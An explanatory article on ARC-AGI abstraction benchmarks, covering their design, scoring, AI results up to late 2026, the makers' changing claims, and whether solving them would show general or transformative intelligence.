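# Whether solving abstraction benchmarks would indicate general intelligence

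## What are abstraction benchmarks, and how well do AI systems do on them?

Abstraction benchmarks test whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, or from a few moves in a game, and apply it to a new case. The best known is ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced its first version in 2019 to test machines on problems they could not have memorised. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now maintains the series, verifies scores and runs a yearly competition.

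For about five years, the largest language models mostly failed the puzzles, which ordinary people solved in half a minute. But in November 2026, the best model scored above 95% on all three versions. People who accept these scores still disagree about whether such a model has general intelligence, partly because artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. ARC Prize uses the term for a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

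### One puzzle, worked through

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper on the newest version, describes the format of the first, ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a handful of paired coloured grids, an input and an output, and a single rule turns every input into its output. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and use a palette of ten colours. The solver then receives one more input, with no instructions in words, and has to produce the matching output with every cell right.

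A very easy puzzle, invented for illustration, uses five-by-five grids with a black background. In the first input, three grey bars, each one cell wide, stand on the bottom edge. From left to right they are 1, 2 and 4 cells high. In the output, the right-hand bar has turned red and nothing else has changed. At least two rules fit so far: the rightmost bar turns red, or the tallest one does. In the second example, the bars are 3, 5 and 2 cells high and the middle one turns red, so the rule is that the tallest bar turns red, wherever it stands.

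The test input has bars of 4, 1 and 3 cells, and the left one must turn red. Language models usually receive the grids as arrays of integers, one number per colour. With 0 for black, 5 for grey and 2 for red, the correct answer is:

```
0 0 0 0 0
2 0 0 0 0
2 0 0 0 5
2 0 0 0 5
2 0 5 0 5
```

A slightly different rule, "the bar with the most cells turns red", produces the same grid because every bar is one cell wide. The answer alone does not show which of the two rules a solver used.

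Even this puzzle requires some prior knowledge. The solver has to see a column of grey cells as one object, compare sizes, and treat the bar as the same bar after its colour changes. ARC-AGI is meant to require only basic notions like these, which its designers call core knowledge priors. Their list for the newest version covers objects that persist and collide, simple geometry (symmetry, rotation, inside and outside), simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things act with a goal. They exclude letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

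Chollet limited the benchmark to notions everyone has to keep prior knowledge from giving some test-takers a head start. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from the use of knowledge and skills a person already has. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the benchmark, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to become good at something new, given what it already knows. If two people become equally good at a strange card game, one after three rounds and the other after three thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition, unless she has already spent years on a similar game.

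Whether the grids measure this quality is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers intend. An accurate instrument can still be a poor test of something else, as a bathroom scale is of fitness.

ARC-AGI belongs to an older family of abstraction tests. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s, the test-taker picks the missing piece of a pattern. In Bongard problems, the solver looks for the property that six drawings share and six others lack. ConceptARC, from 2023, groups ARC-style puzzles by concept, such as "inside" or "above".

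### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the rules longer and more complex. A solver has to apply several rules in sequence, or work out that one shape stands for something else. The bar puzzle would be more like a version 2 puzzle if a coloured cell in the corner determined whether the tallest or the shortest bar changes, and the changed bar then had to slide to the edge. According to the foundation's paper, people take about 30 seconds on average for a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for a version 2 puzzle.

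ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the example pairs with games. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal, and has to work them out while playing and then plan how to win. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action: one of five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. Not every game offers every action. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

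The scoring changed as well, and the results make little sense without it. On versions 1 and 2 the score is the share of puzzles solved. On version 3 ARC Prize counts actions. For each finished level it divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores 1% for that level, not 10%. An unfinished level scores nothing. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third. Models get capped extra credit for using fewer actions than the human, but this cannot make up for unfinished levels. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

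ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that finished every level just inside that limit would score about 4% overall. The best score at launch was about 0.5%, so the models of the time left most levels unfinished. Because of the squaring, 30% on version 3 is also a different achievement from 30% on version 2, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* rightly warned against comparing the two scales.

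### Public and hidden puzzles

ARC Prize publishes some of its puzzles and holds back the rest. Anyone can study the public set or train a model on it, so a high score there proves little. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a program that gets 100% on the public games of version 3 by replaying moves that humans had made. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. These run on their makers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send the puzzles there, which creates a small risk of leakage. It guards the private set more closely and uses it for the official competition. Version 3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones, and ARC Prize deliberately made the public games easier.

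Keeping puzzles secret is a defence against Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop measuring what people chose it to measure. A company that wants a good ARC-AGI score can prepare for ARC-AGI in particular, which may raise its score without improving anything else. Hidden puzzles make this harder, but a developer can still prepare by generating large numbers of similar puzzles.

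### The systems that take the test

Most of the systems in the recent results are language models. A base model is a language model trained to predict text, without reasoning training. A reasoning model has had such training, mostly by reinforcement learning, and works through a problem at length before it answers. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, base models still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026, more than six years after its release, whereas OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, had begun to make progress on it in late 2024.

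A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory between steps and how its context (the text it has in view at any moment) is handled. The harness may matter little on a single grid puzzle, but it matters more in a game that runs for hundreds of moves, because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the rules again. OpenAI (2026) reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that scores for its model GPT-5.6 Sol tripled with two settings that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations.

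In spring 2026, ARC Prize planned to calculate its official scores without a harness, giving every model the same fixed prompt. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state and condenses long conversations, much like OpenAI's two settings.

### The scores from 2020 to 2026

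The first ARC competition ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, and drew 913 teams. The winner scored about 20% with a brute-force program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. Variations on this method dominated for three more years. In 2024 the leading entries turned to test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the examples from the puzzle it is about to solve. The foundation's 2026 paper reports the result as 53.5%, while ARC Prize (2024) reported a competition high of 55.5% when it announced the winners.

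An early version of o3, called o3-preview, followed in December 2024. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), reports that it scored 75% on version 1 at $200 a puzzle and 88% at more than $1,000 a puzzle. The 2025 competition moved to version 2, with strict limits on computing, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. Competition entries and commercial models therefore ran under very different conditions, and they were also tested on different hidden sets.

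During 2026, commercial models nearly solved both grid versions of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's July model scored 97.5% and 90.4% on them. Version 3 remained difficult for about six months. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported two scores for the same model, one for each harness, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's running list, *Results*, continues to 20 November.

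| Date | Version | System | Score | Puzzle set | Verified by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Kaggle winner, program search | about 20% | private | competition (*ARC-AGI-3*) |
| 2024 | 1 | competition entry, test-time training | 53.5% | private | competition (*ARC-AGI-3*) |
| Dec 2024 | 1 | OpenAI o3-preview | 75%; 88% at higher cost | semi-private | ARC Prize (figures from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)*) |
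| Nov 2025 | 2 | NVARC, competition winner | 24% | private | competition (*ARC Prize 2025*) |
| Mar 2026 | 3 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | semi-private | ARC Prize (*ARC-AGI-3*) |
| Jun 2026 | 1 | Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | not listed | ARC Prize |
| Jul 2026 | 2 | Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | semi-private | ARC Prize |
| Jul 2026 | 3 | Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | semi-private | ARC Prize |
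| Sep 2026 | 3 | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | semi-private | ARC Prize |
| Sep 2026 | 3 | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | semi-private | ARC Prize |
| Nov 2026 | 2 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not listed | ARC Prize |
| Nov 2026 | 3 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | not listed | ARC Prize |

The best early scores reported for version 3 differ slightly by source, but all are below 1%. In March, The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, ahead of Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. The foundation's April paper lists Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50%.

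The choice of harness in September matters much more. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrected the outlet's own earlier coverage, pointed out that the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. The November list does not name a harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 is in line with the Provider Adapter run, so GPT-6.2's perfect score probably comes from a similar setup.

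Google and Anthropic have joined OpenAI among the top scorers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.09% on version 3 in November, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.72%. On version 1, ten models from these three companies have scored 98.5% since June, and none has scored higher. This seems more likely to reflect a ceiling in the test, perhaps caused by a few faulty or ambiguous puzzles, than a limit the models happen to share.

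Below the leaders, a system can solve nearly all the version 1 puzzles, which AI systems struggled with for five years, and still do badly on version 3's games, which untrained people can finish. Inkling 2 Small, a model that the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on version 1, 81.7% on version 2 and 2.55% on version 3. The October edition of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%.

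The 2026 competition uses the private games of version 3, and ARC Prize has scheduled the results for 4 December 2026.

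## What do the makers of ARC-AGI say a solution would show?

In June 2024, a day after opening its first competition, ARC Prize replied to critics who thought that solving coloured puzzles would not matter. It wrote in its *Day 1 Update* that beating ARC-AGI is "necessary, but not sufficient, for real-world AGI" (ARC Prize, 2024). The makers have held that position since, but their expectations of what a solution would bring have changed considerably.

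According to ARC Prize, beating the benchmark is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. On this view, a system that cannot beat it is not an AGI, but a system that beats it might not be one either. Similarly, an accountant has to be able to add, but most people who can add are not accountants.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI implies that any AGI must be able to learn to solve ARC-AGI puzzles. If an AGI can acquire any human skill, and people can learn to solve these puzzles, then an AGI can too. The argument depends on accepting the definition, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the definition may be too narrowly based on one class of puzzle.

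ARC Prize also had to decide what counts as beating the benchmark. It set the 2024 target at 85%, after considering 95% to 100%, and called the choice "somewhat arbitrary". At launch it wrongly equated 85% with the average human score on the public evaluation puzzles, but it withdrew the claim a day later because researchers had published human results only for the easier training puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* sets a higher bar for version 3, which a system beats by matching or exceeding human action efficiency, on average, across private games that it sees for the first time.

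### What Chollet expected in 2019

Chollet's first account of what a solution would show was both more ambitious and more cautious than the 2024 slogan. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he presented the puzzles as a measure of a human-like form of general fluid intelligence. He suggested that a program that solved them as well as a person does could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence. Because it would start from the same basic notions as people, its range might come close to that of human cognition.

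Chollet called these claims "highly speculative" and wrote that they might fail, as Allen Newell's hopes for chess had. Newell, one of the founders of AI research, had hoped in 1973 that progress in chess would bring progress across a range of mental abilities. Chess programs later beat the world champion but could do nothing else. Chollet saw that the same could happen with his puzzles if they turned out to have shortcuts that require no intelligence.

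He also admitted that nobody had shown the test to be valid, meaning that a good score predicts good performance elsewhere. He planned to add more puzzles and suggested that a later format might be interactive.

### The promises of 2024

By 2024, several generations of language models had failed to solve the puzzles, and their makers were making bolder claims. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2024) called ARC-AGI the only AI evaluation that measures general intelligence. It also said that scaling up language models would not enable them to learn new skills, and that a solution was "on the critical path towards AGI". *ARC Prize 2024*, the technical report by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) at the end of the competition, described generalisation to novel tasks as "the essence of intelligence".

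The "critical path" claim is a forecast that researchers who solve the puzzles will have discovered something AGI needs. ARC Prize compared such a discovery to the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and expected it to matter much more. Researchers would still have to build on it and scale it up.

ARC Prize's boldest promise, made in the *Day 1 Update*, was that a solution to ARC-AGI would, "at a minimum", solve the problem of low user trust. It called this the biggest problem for AI products and attributed it to models hallucinating and giving inaccurate or inconsistent answers. It explained that solving the benchmark means writing a program that can generalise from basic notions to unseen tasks with exacting accuracy.

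The promise of greater reliability depends on what counts as a solution. A program with a general ability to learn new rules exactly would be more reliable almost by definition. A high score alone is much weaker evidence of reliability, because a system may have achieved it without that ability.

In the week of the launch, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, whether a score of 80% within a year would put language models on track to AGI. Chollet answered that it would depend on how the model had done it. A model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be using memorisation. If a system had trained only on core knowledge and did not try to cover the space of possible puzzles by brute force, its success would probably be a "huge milestone", though not necessarily AGI.

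If a high score counts as a solution, the foundation's later writing shows that the reliability promise has failed. By April 2026, reasoning models were doing well on the grid puzzles. Yet in *ARC-AGI-3* the foundation said their usefulness for automation depended on the underlying model already knowing the field well and on the field providing an exact check for each answer. It said their ability in novel fields was still limited, and gave this as a main reason they fell short of AGI.

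### After o3

OpenAI's o3-preview passed the 85% threshold on 20 December 2024, in a run too expensive to qualify for the public leaderboard. In ARC Prize's announcement, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and said the model was arguably approaching human-level performance on this kind of puzzle. He also said it was not AGI. The model still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score below 30% on version 2, where a smart person would score over 95%. He wrote that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI" and that ARC Prize had made this point dozens of times that year.

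In the same post, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A single benchmark cannot show this, because it contains only the tasks its designers thought of.

He gave his most modest reading of version 1 on Bluesky on 6 January 2025, writing that he had designed it as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence. In his view, a system that fails it is almost completely unable to adapt to unfamiliar situations. A system that passes has non-zero fluid intelligence, but the result shows "rather little" about how much it has or how close it is to a person.

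### The residual gap

As AI systems improved, the makers of ARC-AGI came to describe it as a series of benchmarks that tracks what people still do better than machines. *ARC Prize 2025*, the plan for that year's competition, said future versions would focus on shrinking this gap "towards zero". In 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* called the difference between current AI and human-level AGI the "residual gap" and described it as a moving target by definition.

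The residual gap is the set of tasks that people can learn but that a given system can't learn as efficiently as they do. By ARC Prize's definition, AGI is reached when no such tasks remain. Each version of the benchmark is a sample of the gap as its designers saw it at the time.

When version 2 came out, ARC Prize (2025) said that the benchmark's tasks expose gaps that companies do not close just by scaling up their models. When version 3 launched, ARC Prize (2026) described the target as the gap between AI that can follow instructions and AI that can explore, learn and adapt in unfamiliar situations.

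ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that the designers look for tasks ordinary people find easy because the human mind is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. A lack of knowledge could explain why a model fails a doctoral physics question, but it is a less likely explanation when the model fails a game that an untrained adult can work out in ten minutes.

Because the designers look for tasks that current systems do badly, a launch score near zero does not show that those systems have almost none of the abilities humans have. A pupil would likewise get a low mark on an exam made up only of questions she got wrong last year, however much she knew. A rise from 0.5% to 99.9% shows that systems can now do one set of tasks, but they may have improved much less on other tasks that humans do better.

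The time each version lasts may be more informative than any one score. Version 1 lasted about five years before a system scored above 85% on the semi-private puzzles, version 2 at most sixteen months, and version 3 a little over five months. If tasks that stay hard for AI become harder to find, Chollet himself counts that as evidence that AGI is getting nearer. But later versions may have lasted less time partly because companies prepared for the tests, in which case AGI is approaching more slowly than these figures suggest.

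ARC Prize has said it is working on a successor, but it had not presented a finished design by September 2026. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of a broadcast, reported in March that work on a fourth version had begun and that the foundation planned a fifth. In September, when ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, it wrote that it was still exploring what the next generation should test. It mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and open-ended innovation, but gave no name, format or release date for the benchmark.

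Both candidates would depart from tasks that ordinary people find easy. Most people cannot improve an AI system, and few ever make a discovery. Humanity as a whole does these things, over years and with much specialised knowledge. Passing such a benchmark might come closer to being sufficient for AGI, but failing it would no longer be much evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, because most people would fail too.

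### Did the makers move the goalposts?

Given this history, an obvious criticism is that the makers release a harder test whenever AI systems get close to solving the current one, and then say the old one never proved much.

The best evidence for the charge is a clip from Chollet's 2024 interview, which Patel (2024) published as *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI*. Patel asks whether a model that reached 80%, or the average person's score, within a year would be AGI, and Chollet replies, "Quite possibly yes." A forum post from the time, *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, described Patel as happy that a sceptic of language models had set a clear threshold instead of moving the goalposts. Six months later o3-preview reached that threshold, and Chollet said it was not AGI.

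The dates of these texts contradict the simplest form of this charge. ARC Prize published "necessary, but not sufficient" on 12 June 2024, half a year before o3-preview's result. "Quite possibly" is also weaker than the "probably" in the clip's title. In Patel's full interview, Chollet had already said that his verdict would depend on how a model reached its score.

It is less clear that o3-preview broke that condition. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and gave no further details. Chollet had objected in the interview to training on millions of generated puzzles, but accepted that a model might need some training to learn core knowledge.

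The makers were already planning version 2 before o3's result, so they did not invent it in response. Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that he wanted to release an "ARC 2.0" later that year, because the original puzzles overlapped with one another and some might resemble material online. In September, when the best competition score was 46%, ARC Prize committed money to developing the next version (*3-Month Update*, 2024). The December post traces the work on version 2 back to 2022 and mentions that a third generation was under way. The makers wrote that post after o3's result, but the June and September statements came before it.

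The target did move in the sense that the 2025 competition asked for 85% on version 2, although no competition entry had yet reached 85% on version 1. This made the prize harder to win, but it did not deny credit to a winning entry, because there had been none. The rules on computing power and open-source code, which kept o3-preview from claiming the prize, also predated its result.

A milder criticism still holds, which is that Chollet and ARC Prize have weakened their claims about what a solution would show. In 2019 Chollet thought that a solver's range might approach that of human cognition. In June 2024 ARC Prize expected a solution to eliminate hallucination and to matter more than the Transformer. By January 2025, when version 1 was close to solved, passing it was taken to show non-zero fluid intelligence and little else. The foundation also described the series in 2024 as measuring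 general intelligence, whereas *ARC-AGI Series* describes it as measuring progress towards general intelligence.

Chollet had warned in 2019 that his speculative claim might be wrong, and revising it after the evidence came in was good practice. But the makers did not present the change as a failed prediction. In the o3 post, Chollet treated the result as proof that architecture matters more than scale, a view he already held. He did not revisit the promise that a solution would fix hallucination.

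The makers answer the general charge by saying that the series has to change as AI does. Chollet (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, called version 2 a tool for measuring progress towards more general and human-like AI, and measuring progress takes a sequence of tests. This reply is coherent, but if the series changes by definition, no score on any one version can show that AGI has arrived. That judgment then depends on when the designers run out of ideas for new tasks, and Chollet's criterion sets no limit on how long they should keep looking.

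The public has sometimes heard a stronger claim. In April 2026 Semafor reported the foundation's claim that version 3 would serve as a warning when true AGI arrived. The same article reported Chollet's more careful statement that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize's verdict on Astra in September was consistent with Chollet's statement. Readers who had expected the test to signal the arrival of AGI had more reason to feel that the standard had been changed.

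### How much should a pass or a failure change an estimate?

A result can be strong evidence for AGI without being proof of it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how strong. For a pass it gives:

```
P(general | pass) =        P(general) × P(pass | general)
                    ───────────────────────────────────────────
                      P(general) × P(pass | general)
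                    + P(not general) × P(pass | not general)
```

The vertical bar means "given", so P(pass | not general) is the probability that a system passes given that it is not general. If passing guaranteed general intelligence, this probability would be zero, and a pass would raise the estimated probability that the system is general to 100%.

Suppose, for illustration, that before the test someone thinks a new system has a 10% chance of being general. She also thinks a general system would pass 95% of the time, with the other 5% allowing for faulty puzzles or an awkward format. She would then expect about 100 of 1,000 such systems to be general, and about 95 of those to pass.

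If non-general systems pass only 5% of the time, 45 of the other 900 pass. General systems then account for 95 of the 140 passes, so a pass raises her estimate from 10% to about 68%. If non-general systems pass 60% of the time, 540 of them pass. General systems then account for 95 of the 635 passes, so a pass raises her estimate to only about 15%.

A failure lowers her estimate to about 1% in both cases, because only 5 of the 100 general systems fail, compared with 855 or 360 of the others. The table adds a second person, who starts at 50%.

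| Estimate before the test | How often systems that are not general pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 60% | 61% | 11% |

Much of the dispute over ARC-AGI is about the second column, the chance that a system that isn't general would pass. Two people who disagree only about that chance will draw very different conclusions from the same pass. Someone who thinks before the test that a system has a 10% chance of being general, and wants to be 95% sure after it passes, has to believe that systems that aren't general pass less than about once in 180 attempts.

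For version 1, the makers' own evidence suggests that the rate was much higher than that. In the o3 post, ARC Prize noted that basic brute-force methods had been able to reach up to 50% years earlier. It also reported that a large ensemble of low-compute competition programs, which nobody considered generally intelligent, scored 81% on the private puzzles, just under the target.

The calculation also explains why Chollet wanted to know how a model had got its score. A narrow system is much more likely to pass if it has practised on millions of similar puzzles. Evidence about a model's training therefore changes the pass rate for narrow systems used in the formula, so the same score can be strong evidence of general intelligence in one case and weak evidence in another.

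Passing several versions is stronger evidence of general intelligence than passing one, though perhaps not much stronger. If systems that are not general pass each version 60% of the time, and the results are independent, passing three versions raises the estimated probability that a system is general from 10% to about 31%. But the results are unlikely to be independent, because whatever helps a narrow system pass one version may help it pass the next. The increase would then be smaller.

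How strongly a failure counts against a system being general depends mainly on the assumption that a general system would almost always pass. Someone who gives a general system only an even chance of passing, because general intelligence may not require this kind of puzzle-solving, should react much less to a failure. If systems that are not general pass 5% of the time, a failure would lower her estimate of the probability that the system is general from 10% to about 5.5%.

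## Does an AI system need to solve these puzzles to be general or transformative?

ARC Prize calls its benchmark necessary for AGI. This could mean that an AI system must be able to solve the benchmark to count as AGI under ARC Prize's definition, to perform at a human level in most kinds of work, or to be transformative. Transformative AI changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles human intelligence. Someone can accept the first of these claims and reject the other two.

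### What the definition requires

An AGI would have to be able to solve these puzzles nearly by definition, because an AGI in ARC Prize's sense could learn anything people can. The Decoder reported that when version 3 of the benchmark came out, Chollet said that either AGI is possible, in which case a true AGI will eventually solve the benchmark, or AI is a tool that will always need human help with each new task.

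But the definition does not require a score near 100%. ARC Prize included a game if at least two of ten testers finished it, and it takes its baseline from the better performers among those who finished each level. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The estimate is plausible because the formula heavily penalizes unfinished levels and extra moves, though OpenAI had a reason to make the standard look demanding, since its own model had just done badly. If the estimate is right, a system that learned as well as the average tester would score about 48%.

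The definition also assumes that the solver can perceive the puzzle. A blind mathematician can't play a game of coloured cells on a screen, but that doesn't show that she lacks general intelligence.

Under other definitions of AGI, whether a system would have to be good at ARC-AGI is a question of fact. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter essay from mid-2026, Alberto rejects economic definitions because even a construction crane does economically relevant work. He holds that there is no AGI until AI has saturated every version of ARC-AGI. He also suggests that AI companies changed the definition to suit their business, but OpenAI published its charter a year before ARC-AGI existed.

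### Research results from models that scored under 1%

In spring 2026, the leading models could barely play version 3's games, but they were doing work that most people would find much harder.

ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50% on version 3 of its benchmark, but in February the same model found a construction that solves part of an open problem on which the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been stuck for several weeks. The problem concerns a three-dimensional grid that wraps around at its edges, and the task was to divide the grid's arrows into three closed routes, each visiting every point once, for any grid size above two. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) recounts that Knuth's friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to the model, which tried 31 approaches in about an hour before finding a construction for odd sizes. Stappers checked it up to size 101, and Knuth then proved that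 it works for every odd size.

The mathematician Will Brian and his co-author Paul Larson published a conjecture in 2019 that they could not settle. *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that two users got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 could each solve the problem at least some of the time. This may be the cleanest comparison available between solving such a problem and scoring well on version 3, because all three models had verified version 3 scores, the highest of which was 0.50%.

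The other two cases in the table are closer to ordinary work, but the companies reported the figures themselves. The figures come from OpenAI's *Το GPT‑5.5 είναι εδώ!* (2026), the Greek edition of its GPT-5.5 launch announcement, and from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date | Achievement | Model and its version 3 score | Weakness of the comparison |
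|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2026 | Construction for the odd case of Knuth's problem | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.50% | A person coached the model |
| Spring 2026 | Solution to Brian and Larson's conjecture | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.40%; GPT-5.4, 0.20%; Opus 4.6, 0.50% | GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved it first, is a different version |
| Apr 2026 | 84.9% wins or ties on GDPval, a test of knowledge work in 44 occupations | GPT-5.5, 0.43% | The tasks are well specified |
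| May 2026 | More than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic | Several Claude models; Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% | The figure does not separate the models |

OpenAI also credited GPT-5.5 with a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before some pattern is certain to appear. An internal version of the model with a custom harness found that proof, so the result is less comparable with the 0.43% score.

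A single clear exception is enough to refute a claim that one thing is necessary for another. These cases show that a model can contribute to research mathematics or write much of a company's software without first doing well on ARC-AGI-3.

These results do not show human-level performance in most work. GDPval tasks come with stated requirements, whereas people in the same occupations often have to decide what needs doing. Anthropic acknowledged large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals. Claude also needed supervision in the mathematics. Stappers had to restart it after errors and repeatedly remind it to record its progress. When he asked for the even case, it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its test programs correctly. Other people later resolved the even case with other models, and one of the results was a 14-page proof that GPT-5.4 Pro wrote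 without human editing.

ARC-AGI may test a narrower ability than its name suggests, which would explain the mismatch. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) classes the puzzles as visuospatial reasoning and perceptual analogy, and says that serious inductive reasoning, as in science, almost always involves language and explicit hypotheses. If so, a language model could be strong in mathematics and weak on grid puzzles without contradiction. This explanation fits the static puzzles better than the games, which also require a player to explore and work out a goal.

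The mismatch among frontier models was brief. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on version 3, and ARC Prize attributed the rise to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. By autumn, the leading models did well on both the games and research mathematics. The spring results show that models can be strong in one ability and weak in the other for a while, but developers may find it hard to improve one much further without also improving the other.

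### Could AI transform the economy without learning efficiently?

Machines that could not learn at all brought about the industrial revolution, so a technology does not logically need fluid intelligence to be transformative. It is unclear whether AI could have a comparable effect today while remaining a slow learner.

ARC Prize has supplied much of the argument that an AI system could be transformative without solving these puzzles. It thinks reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows the field well and there is an exact way to check answers. Companies can therefore automate one field at a time by collecting the relevant knowledge, building a checker, having the model attempt many tasks, and training it on the successful attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that investment will go first to fields where this is profitable, and lists scientific work such as drug discovery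 among the candidates. The paper also says it is now widely recognised that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

Slow learning matters less when a company can copy the trained model. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours of practice to learn a job, and a model needs 100,000 times as much, or 100 million hours. By Chollet's measure, the model is far less intelligent. But the company can train the model once and copy it a million times, while training a million people would take a billion hours, ten times what the model needs. This comparison doesn't hold if the job changes before training finishes, if each case is unique, or if practice is dangerous or can't be simulated.

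Some writers on AI have long preferred to separate a system's ability to learn from its usefulness. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed defining transformative AI by its effects. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler described general capability as a growing collection of specialised services, including services that develop new ones. He argued that common definitions of superintelligence conflate the ability to learn with competence at tasks. In his view, the collection can be general even if no single system in it is. This also allows a third possibility besides the two Chollet gives, AGI and a tool that always needs people, because adapting AI to a new task could itself become an automated service.

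In a related argument about AI research, Anthropic says that ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It already finds Claude good at such work. In one experiment, Claude-powered agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

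Even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, Anthropic expects progress to speed up. If choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time and AI does the rest without needing more of their time, each researcher can direct up to 20 times as much work. The gain will be smaller if faster research produces more surprises that only people can handle.

### Why novelty might still be the obstacle

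ARC Prize replies that real work is full of situations nobody prepared for. After reviewing 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, it argued that agents will meet unfamiliar websites, internal tools and workflows, and will fail there in much the same way they fail in the games.

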